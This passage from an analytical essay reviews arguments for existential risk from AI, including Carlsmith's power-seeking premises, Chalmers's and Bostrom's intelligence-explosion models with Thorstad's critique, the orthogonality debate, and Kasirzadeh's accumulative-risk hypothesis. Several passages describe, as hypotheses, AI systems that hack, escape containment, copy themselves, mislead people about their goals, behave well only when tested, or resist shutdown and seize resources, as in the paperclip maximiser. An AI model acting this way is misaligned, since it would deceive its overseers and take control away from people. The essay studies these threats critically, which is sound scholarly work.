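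Carlsmith takes this as a rudimentary case of systems discovering that resources are useful. It supports a mild form of Goal Pursuit, since the agents sought control of things they hadn't been rewarded for controlling. He adds that it isn't clear how much planning was involved, and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour and may have been hoping for it. The behaviour therefore isn't evidence of misalignment, and taking a ramp in a game isn't evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

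Incidents outside such games could show more. Carlsmith suggests looking for, among other things, AI systems that hack, break out of contained environments, copy themselves, mislead people about their goals or coordinate illicitly with each other. Any of these would bear on his third and fourth premises, provided that the behaviour came from the system's own objectives and not from an instruction or a mistake. The system's goal matters too. A system that broke into a computer to get a better score on a test would have sought unauthorised access as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts, but its goal might extend no further than the score. Such an incident would be weak evidence for the fifth premise, which concerns whether this behaviour could grow until people had permanently lost control.

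Carlsmith calls incidents of this sort warning shots. He thinks they should make people very worried, but he is much less confident that they would make people safe. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they would detect. To do this, the system would need to know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. If a system has that knowledge, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well after release.

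The argument risks becoming immune to evidence if bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour is just what a clever schemer would display. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks it plausible that training hard against the power-seeking that developers can observe would remove much of it. He gives his fourth premise only 65% partly because he expects a good number of warning shots before any very large failure. These would give people time to respond, though he doubts whether they would use it. People had long warning of climate change, for example, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s.

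## Arguments from a singularity

Unlike Carlsmith's argument, an older family of arguments depends on AI improving itself at a runaway pace. The idea comes from Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat everyone at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The name "singularity" came later, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People now use it for anything from rapid, unpredictable technological change to speed and intelligence going to infinity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses it to mean Good's intelligence explosion and turns the idea into an argument whose premises one can deny.

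### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If they do, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
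3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI far beyond human level (AI++) before too long. The argument allows plenty of time, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

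Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a shortage of energy would be a situational defeater. Motivational defeaters include a ban on the research, a general loss of interest, and an AI+ system's decision that a successor would not be in its interests. The definition is narrow enough to keep the argument from being a tautology, which it would be if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity. For example, if more intelligent machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

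The clause still makes the conclusion conditional, and Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle. Cadets and staff he discussed this with at the West Point military academy generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Bales and colleagues also expect any resistance to be local and temporary as long as no global body can enforce a permanent moratorium. They find little comfort in situational defeaters, since a disaster bad enough to end AI progress permanently would probably itself be a global catastrophe.

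Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. One could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers admits that every approach to AI had so far proved harder than its pioneers expected.

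The second premise depends on how people first achieve AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't have a cleverer child by reproducing more skilfully. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect emulation of a person is only as intelligent as that person. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. For Chalmers, the premise would still hold if the first human-level AI came from a method that isn't extendible, as long as that AI would help people find one that is, as a large group of fast emulated researchers might.

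### Proportional and diminishing returns

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and then to 2.5%. The table starts with a designer whose intelligence is set at 100 and compares these two cases with a third, in which the gains shrink more slowly.

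| Gain in successive generations | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 110 | 121 | 133 | 259 | 11,739 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 110 | 116 | 119 | 133 | 156 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 110 | 116 | 118 | 121 | 121 |

Suppose that superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers offers as an illustration. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, this takes 49 generations. If the gains start at 10% and halve each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gain in generation $n$ is 10% divided by $n$ (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes roughly $6 \times 10^{19}$ generations. So a critic of the proportionality thesis can accept that intelligence has no upper limit and still argue that the gains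 shrink too quickly to matter.

The table leaves out time. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster hardware for themselves. If their speed doubles after every two years of work in their own subjective time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Physics would stop this at some point. But even with diminishing returns to intelligence, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a very large rise in speed could have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

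Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says that 10% gains would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. He also argues that a fairly small gap in design ability explains why Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers. He also says it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Thorstad seems right on all of this, though his reply shows only that the thesis is unsupported,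 not that it is false.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a different version, which lets the problem itself become harder or easier:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's term for the point when the AI starts to supply most of it is "crossover". After that, any gain in the system's ability adds proportionally to the effort going into its next gain. Bales and colleagues observe that Bostrom therefore also relies on a kind of proportionality thesis.

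The effect of crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that optimization power is proportional to intelligence, $I$, and recalcitrance to $I^{p}$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=k\,I^{\,1-p}.$$

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of gaining each further unit of intelligence, is constant ($p=0$), intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to the intelligence already reached ($p=1$), growth is only linear, even though the AI is doing the research. If it is inversely proportional to that intelligence ($p=-1$), growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

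Bostrom's most dramatic figures use the last of these. He asks readers to imagine a system that has doubled in capacity every 18 months while the design effort stayed roughly constant. Going from 4 units to 8 then takes no more effort than going from 1 to 2, though it adds four times as many units, so each unit must be getting cheaper. At crossover the system's own effort equals the constant outside effort, $c$. If one adds the two together and lets recalcitrance keep falling, then in suitable units

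$$\frac{dI}{dt}=(c+I)\,I.$$

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

The doubling time comes from Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, together with advances in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. He cites a review by economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital. He also denies that doubling a computer's hardware doubles its intelligence. He reads the same history as showing that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's equation doesn't give even exponential growth.

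Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Researchers could improve the first brain emulations quickly, feed systems more data, perhaps the whole Library of Congress, or run them on better hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but sees no reason why such gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that only a single insight might be missing, or that systems might suddenly progress once they can apply general reasoning to their own design. Thorstad says these possibilities add little to the original hope of an explosion without evidence that they are likely.

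### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad also objects more broadly that a singularity needs very fast growth for a very long time. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. Even a doubling every two years would take twenty years. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that growth will be this fast or faster through many generations of machines, and so the claim needs unusually strong evidence. Fast growth in the past isn't enough to show that it will continue. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

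Research often slows because people make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where the remaining fish are shrewder and deeper down. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks handing the research to machines won't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. Progress also has bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, whoever designs them, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

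None of this rules out an explosion, because research effort could grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. Moore's law lasted as long as it did because effort grew in this way. An AI system that can do research may be cheap to copy, so the supply of research effort could grow much faster than the human population ever has. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the question as whether recursive improvement will outweigh diminishing returns. Thorstad notes that several defenders of a singularity already build declining research productivity into their models. His case is stronger against Chalmers and Bostrom, who gave hardly any evidence about which effect would be larger, than against the idea that effort might grow faster than difficulty.

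### What it means to be 10% more intelligent

All of these growth rates presuppose that intelligence can be measured on the right kind of scale, a problem that Bales and colleagues think has received too little attention. To say that the capacity to design systems, $C$, is proportional to intelligence, $I$, is to say that $C = aI$ for some positive constant $a$. This makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied by numbers. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, the proportionality thesis can't be formulated, so it is neither true nor false.

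Suppose three successive systems score 10, 100 and 1,000 on a test, a tenfold improvement each time. If the testers report the logarithms instead, the scores become 1, 2 and 3, and the improvement falls from 100% to 50%. Both scales put the systems in the same order, so if there is nothing to measure beyond that order, there is no fact about whether the returns are diminishing. Chalmers sees part of this difficulty. He concedes that rescaling the measure can make his argument fail, and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions. But while we can judge by intuition that Turing was more intelligent than a mouse, we can't judge how many times more intelligent he was.

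The same difficulty affects one of Thorstad's objections. He argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. But the survey measured chess performance by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to tenfold odds, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's other example is harder to dismiss. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who does say so must explain what the number means, and why a machine a few thousand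 times more intelligent than a person would then be so formidable.

Chalmers offers a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability, meaning one for which any increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be an example. The argument also requires a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. This version helps with the measurement problem, because only the self-amplifying ability needs a scale with meaningful ratios, and the time a system takes to finish a given piece of research provides one. The other abilities need only an ordering from less to more, since Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in the first ability will take them past any given level. However, someone then has to show that the abilities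 are linked, since programming ability could grow explosively without any improvement in the ability to make peace.

Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case, but they consider the proportionality thesis less outlandish than it sounds. A gain in one system's intelligence may lead to better designs indirectly, by giving human engineers an idea for a quite different system. The effect needn't be certain or immediate, and could take years of trial and error. The thesis also has to hold only for the steps needed to reach AI++. These concessions make the thesis easier to believe, but they also make the explosion slower. At two years a step, the 49 generations in the example above would take 98 years, which is hard to reconcile with "soon after".

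### AI research on AI in 2026

When Chalmers wrote, AI systems that helped design their successors were hypothetical. Bales and colleagues define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that rapid recursive improvement will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. AI companies say it now does, though there is not yet agreement that AI is generally as intelligent as a person. Chalmers had allowed for this, noting that recursive improvement could in principle begin well below human level. It is still unclear whether AI's contribution speeds up progress enough to make it self-sustaining.

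Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at the company. Between 2021 and 2023, staff wrote the code themselves. They then began asking chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which can write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news report on Anthropic's account, says that the company's model, Claude, now writes 80% of its code, up from below 5% before the company previewed its coding tool. Code output per person has risen as much as eightfold. OpenAI has published a similar account of its research staff, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from it under a heading about coding agents reshaping daily work.

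These are large changes, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. The companies are reporting on their own products, and the figures measure code and tool use, not discoveries or the rate at which AI improves. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies. If writing code took up half of a researcher's working time and became eight times faster, and nothing else changed, the whole job would go less than 1.8 times faster. An 80% share of the code doesn't amount to crossover either, because Bostrom weights effort by its quality, and deciding which experiment to run may matter more than coding it. Anthropic treats systems that can fully build their own successors as a possibility, and warns that this could increase the risk of people losing control.

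Even clear evidence that AI was improving faster would leave the cause uncertain, because investors are also paying for more computing power. According to World Commerce Review, which cites the research organisation Epoch AI, the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. To support the singularity hypothesis, one would have to show that AI's own work sped up progress beyond what the extra computing power would have achieved alone.

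Economists have begun to model how AI may speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through a series of simple models of this feedback. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, published a note by two of the paper's nine authors. They say they want to forecast capabilities, which have grown rapidly over the past five years, and to know whether to expect an acceleration. Models like these can show how strong the feedback would have to be for growth to take off. Whether it is that strong has to be measured, and counts of merged code don't show it.

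### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Even if all of Chalmers's premises are true, they show only that there will be AI++, not that this would be bad. Chalmers declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad overall. It might end disease and poverty or destroy the human race. He thinks that much would depend on the systems' values, and that the values of early systems may shape those of later ones. An explosion that began with emulations of human brains would start with roughly human values.

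An argument from a singularity to catastrophe needs further premises about what goals the superintelligence would have and whether anyone could stop it. In Thorstad's account, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that intelligence would grow so quickly that a single project would get far ahead of its rivals, and its AI would end up making the decisions for the whole world. They then use the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to argue that the AI's aims may be bad for people.

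Speed matters in this argument because if superintelligence arrived slowly, other projects would have time to compete for power, and people would have time to learn and respond. The size of the intelligence explosion also matters, since it is supposed to give the AI powers that nobody could resist. Thorstad says that proponents who, like Carlsmith, don't rely on a singularity must explain how more ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could cause an existential catastrophe. He points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one.

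Bales and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could also be a result of power-seeking rather than its cause. A misaligned system might set one off because greater ability would help it achieve its goals.

### Müller and Cannon's two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce what they call the standard argument that AI is an existential risk to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point people lose control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

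Their singularity claim differs from the one Chalmers argued for in that it adds the loss of control and leaves out recursive improvement and its speed. Someone who agreed with everything Thorstad says about growth could still accept it if they expected AI to become superintelligent by some slower route.

Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. They think a machine would need general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities or better, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one happens to have. If each premise uses the meaning that makes it plausible, the argument is invalid, like arguing that banks hold money and rivers have banks, so rivers hold money. If the premises all use the same meaning, they add, at least one of them is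 false. They still think that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed it or used it badly.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. In the usual argument, it would work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why the same machine would never work out that killing everyone is bad, or that it ought to reconsider its goal. They see no reason why a machine that can think about anything relevant wouldn't consider these questions too.

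Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. A superintelligent machine could certainly reflect on its goals, but it would have to use its present goal as the standard for deciding whether to change them. A machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips. It would usually carry on as before.

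In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser can revise its goal for instrumental reasons. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because giving up its goal will result in more paperclips.

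Häggström also explains why a more intelligent machine might not reach a moral conclusion. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If "bad" means only "bad for winning at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false, and a superintelligent Go player will see that. If "bad" means something else, such as causing suffering, the machine can understand that the claim is true and still have no reason to care.

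Häggström acknowledges a gap in this reply. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover and would then feel compelled to follow, in which case the paperclip maximiser would give up its goal. He had argued that a machine which abandoned paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal, but he admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. He is sceptical about such moral truths, since three separate and contested philosophical claims would all have to hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If the objectively right thing were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might convert human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

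Bales and colleagues offer a simpler objection to Müller and Cannon. Humans have general intelligence in the rich sense, yet some have threatened large parts of humanity, and reflection did not lead them to better goals. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that reflection reliably improves goals, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be the same.

One of the two authors also invited comments on an online forum, where several readers thought that the reconstruction missed what proponents believe. One pointed out that most proponents say a superintelligent AI could escape human control, not that it would. The authors replied that they had meant it would, and conceded that the argument might be different without that assumption. Another reader said that the orthogonality thesis is about goals and not beliefs, so a machine could answer every question about ethics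 correctly without being motivated by the answers. Others objected that an intelligence explosion requires only skill at engineering and programming, which instrumental intelligence seems to include. The authors thought that purely instrumental intelligence would be too limited for that.

The readers' point about ethics seems to refute one form of the charge. If the thesis allows a machine to understand morality, the machine's ability to think about promises or suffering is no evidence against the thesis. Müller and Cannon would need to show that such thoughts would change what the machine does, which Häggström disputes.

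However, settling the meaning of "intelligence" wouldn't show that the risk is large, because the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Häggström argues that as long as the moral truths he describes aren't certain to exist, the probability of catastrophe stays above zero and the argument's conclusion survives. That conclusion is very weak, and he doesn't want readers to take it as his whole view. He puts the risk over the next hundred years near 10%, but that figure doesn't follow from the two premises, and his reasons for it take up a book.

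## Decisive and accumulative risk

The arguments from power-seeking and from a singularity are mostly about AI systems so capable that people could no longer stop them. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without such a system. In her January 2025 manuscript for *Philosophical Studies*, she sets out two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

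Both hypotheses allow a sudden ending, but on the accumulative hypothesis the final event could be fairly modest because society is already fragile. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individual greenhouse gas emissions look minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative hypotheses are best taken as descriptions of two possible routes to catastrophe. Read literally, the accumulative hypothesis rules out decisive risk, since it traces existential risk from AI only to a build-up. Kasirzadeh can't mean this, because she writes elsewhere that the risk is not exclusively decisive, and she wants governments to prepare for both forms. The decisive hypothesis mentions superintelligence, but she says her contrast would hold equally for narrower AI with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in particular fields.

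She calls the decisive view conventional, citing Ord's definition of a catastrophe and Bostrom's work. She names several earlier writers on existential risk who didn't assume it, including Bales and colleagues, but says she concentrates on the decisive view because it has long been predominant.

### How small failures become large ones

Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, a set of methods for studying how the parts of a complex system affect each other. Other researchers have applied it to financial shocks and climate tipping points. She describes four stages.

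Accumulative risk starts with a perturbation, a disturbance that may be quite small, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then propagates to connected parts of the system. Other models may train on the corrupted data, for example, much as the failure of one power station can spread through an electrical grid. Next, error cascades or feedback loops amplify the disturbance. In an error cascade, each system builds on the flawed output of another and makes the error worse. In a feedback loop, the disturbance returns to where it began and grows with each round. Finally, the system may reach a critical threshold, where a small further push changes its behaviour abruptly.

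Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a simple calculation shows how a slow change can have an abrupt result. Suppose that every service that fails causes, on average, $r$ further failures. If $r$ is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of

$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

This comes to 2 failures if $r$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once $r$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until little is left to fail. A society could therefore grow more fragile for years while its accidents stayed manageable, and then an ordinary cause could set off an enormous one. Anything that helps a service keep running when others fail, such as a hospital's backup generator, lowers $r$.

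Kasirzadeh focuses on three parts of the global system. In the economy, AI may replace routine mental work, while most of the gains go to people who already have the means to adapt. In politics, a government that uses AI for surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Military uses of AI affect relations between states, and those relations influence which kinds of AI get developed.

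### The paperclip maximiser

She models the decisive route on the paperclip maximiser in Häggström's example. Bostrom had popularised this thought experiment about superintelligence in 2003. The machine has two reasons to kill people, even though it bears them no ill will. They might switch it off, and their bodies contain matter that it could turn into paperclips.

In Kasirzadeh's analysis, the machine first gains control of computing resources, and its influence then spreads through economic networks and infrastructure. Each gain helps it secure the next one and makes outside intervention less likely to succeed. Kasirzadeh thinks nothing would limit the machine the way a shortage of prey limits a predator population that grows too large.

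She draws three differences between this route and the accumulative one:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the disruption | A single superintelligence | Many AI systems of different kinds, each causing local disruptions |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, because the superintelligence can reach every important part of the global system | Selectively, through particular clusters of institutions and services |
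| How the catastrophe develops | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Disruptions interact and gradually wear down society's resilience |

The paperclip maximiser scenario depends on the claims Bostrom defends about goals and instrumental subgoals, and on the machine being able to overcome all resistance. Accumulative risk could arise even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner wanted.

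### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The story is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves when they expect the authorities to be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income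 falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts set off economic crashes, which lead to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Faults in AI systems spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and the collapse could be irreversible.

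She tells this as a story, without listing premises. To support a conclusion about existential risk, it needs at least seven.

| Premise | One way it could be false |
|---|---|
| 1. Society comes to depend on AI systems with weak security | Operators of power and water supplies keep manual controls |
| 2. AI does serious, lasting damage in several areas | AI improves cyber defence and medicine enough to offset the damage |
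| 3. The harms make each other worse | Distrust of online media makes propaganda less effective |
| 4. Nobody repairs the damage in time | Voters, courts or companies respond to the early harms |
| 5. An event strikes that a healthy society would survive and the weakened one cannot | The weakened society copes, or the event would have ruined a healthy society too |
| 6. The failures spread through most of the world | Some regions run separate systems or disconnect in time |
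| 7. The survivors never recover | They rebuild, even if it takes centuries |

The story illustrates the fifth premise poorly. An attack on the power grids of three continents isn't a modest event, and a world with good public debate and low unemployment might not cope well either. If the attack alone would have been enough, the long build-up was unnecessary and the catastrophe looks decisive. To show that accumulation caused the catastrophe, the story would need a comparison with the same attack on a healthy world.

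Some of the background also plays no part in the collapse. The pathogens never escape, although an engineered disease is perhaps the item on the list most likely to kill billions of people on its own. Kasirzadeh includes rights infringement among the converging causes, but doesn't say which step in the collapse it causes.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without anything like human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world. She adds that the MISTER story shows how a collapse in one region or sector could have rapid global effects.

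This reply supports the sixth premise, about how far the failures spread, but not the seventh. In the calculation above, $r$ determines how many services fail but doesn't affect how soon people restore them. COVID-19 illustrates rapid spread, but it is a poor example of permanent damage because economies recovered and global supply chains helped to produce and distribute the vaccines. The MISTER story doesn't support the seventh premise either, because the objection is that a collapse like the one in the story need not be permanent.

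A better defence might start from the fact that a global collapse leaves no outsiders. When an ancient city fell, its neighbours could take in refugees, preserve its techniques or resettle its land. After a global collapse nobody could do this, so interconnection could slow recovery as well as make the collapse larger. But survivors would still have books, tools and each other, and the argument requires that they never recover, not just that recovery takes a century or two.

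Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the failure of recovery as a separate step that needs its own evidence. They point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some may be able to adapt even after severe disruption. For recovery, it is enough that survivors keep or regain the capacity for a viable human future, even if they don't bring back today's institutions or technologies.

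The paperclip maximiser would still be there after the disaster and would oppose any attempt to rebuild. In the MISTER story, by contrast, many of the harmful AI systems would stop working when the power grids failed. The blackouts would interrupt the propaganda, surveillance and automated trading that had weakened society, so the collapse would remove some of its own causes. Kasirzadeh could add that the wars leave the planet barely habitable, or that some government keeps its surveillance running and uses it to hold power indefinitely. Either addition would need support beyond the fact that the world is tightly connected.

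Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her view, that accumulation poses a catastrophic risk. Her arguments support this much better than they support the existential version. There may also be slow routes to existential catastrophe that involve no collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people could permanently lose influence over civilisation while remaining alive and prosperous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which quotes Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, develops a similar idea. But her own hypothesis ends in collapse, so she needs to explain why nobody would recover from it.

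### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the fourth premise, that nobody repairs the damage in time. He says that in Kasirzadeh's scenario, all the feedback makes the risks worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the scenario treats technology as the driving force of history and people as onlookers.

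Jedlička expects much more conflict. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke the power looms that threatened their livelihoods, and in the 1830s rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that the workers AI displaces may organise more effectively than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled. Resistance might even begin before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the course of society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, and he thinks it could redirect or stop AI development.

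His complaint is a fairer criticism of the MISTER story than of the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative route as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and she says that society's ability to correct itself diminishes, not that it is missing from the start. People in her scenario do react, but their efforts fall short or make things worse. She gives little reason to expect these failures in every country.

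Opposition wouldn't necessarily prevent a collapse, however. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he expects some of the coming conflicts to be violent. In Kasirzadeh's framework, violent conflict would be one more disruption. The effect of resistance would depend on its form. A strike that forces a company to keep human operators could make society more resilient, while a campaign of sabotage could make it less resilient.

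Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. He argues that the European Union's regulation and social protection may soften the shock of job losses, and that China's government has tighter control over how people use AI. If AI spreads at different speeds and under different rules, some regions may escape the worst damage and be able to help others rebuild. The MISTER story contains a version of this difficulty, because its two economic blocs use separate technologies and standards, which divides the world further but should also make it harder for a technical failure in one bloc to spread to the other.

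Jedlička thinks that AI could lead to many different futures, including some like the scenarios of gradual catastrophe he criticises, but that a smooth decline is among the less likely.

### Can anyone measure the build-up?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. If the danger lies in the combined effect of many small disruptions, it may be impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is an advantage. The paperclip maximiser scenario is simple and elegant, but it leaves out how AI interacts with the rest of the world. Researchers can use a model that includes those interactions to work out what to monitor, such as critical thresholds and early signs of instability. She hopes researchers will test and refine the hypothesis with computer simulations.

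A more realistic model isn't necessarily easier to use. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later work, and acknowledges uncertainty about how different feedback loops interact and which signs would show that a threshold is near. Until someone specifies those signs in advance, ten quiet years could mean that society is resilient, or that it is fragile and has been lucky. But finding such signs doesn't look hopeless. In the simple calculation, growing fragility shows up early, because accidents spread further than similar ones used to. Engineers could look for this pattern in power failures, for example, long before any collapse.

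Damage to trust and judgement is harder to detect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses harms that may develop through repeated use of AI even when every answer is acceptable. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be contributing, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Averages can also hide differences between people. In one study the paper cites, social media use was associated with higher well-being in some adolescents and lower well-being in others, with little or no association in the rest.

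Li and colleagues conclude that these harms call for careful long-term studies, and that the difficulty of measuring them is not evidence that they are absent. This is reasonable, but the difficulty doesn't show that the harms exist either. To support Kasirzadeh's second and third premises, someone would also have to show that harm to individual users weakens institutions, and that weakness in one institution spreads to others.

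### Social harms and existential risk

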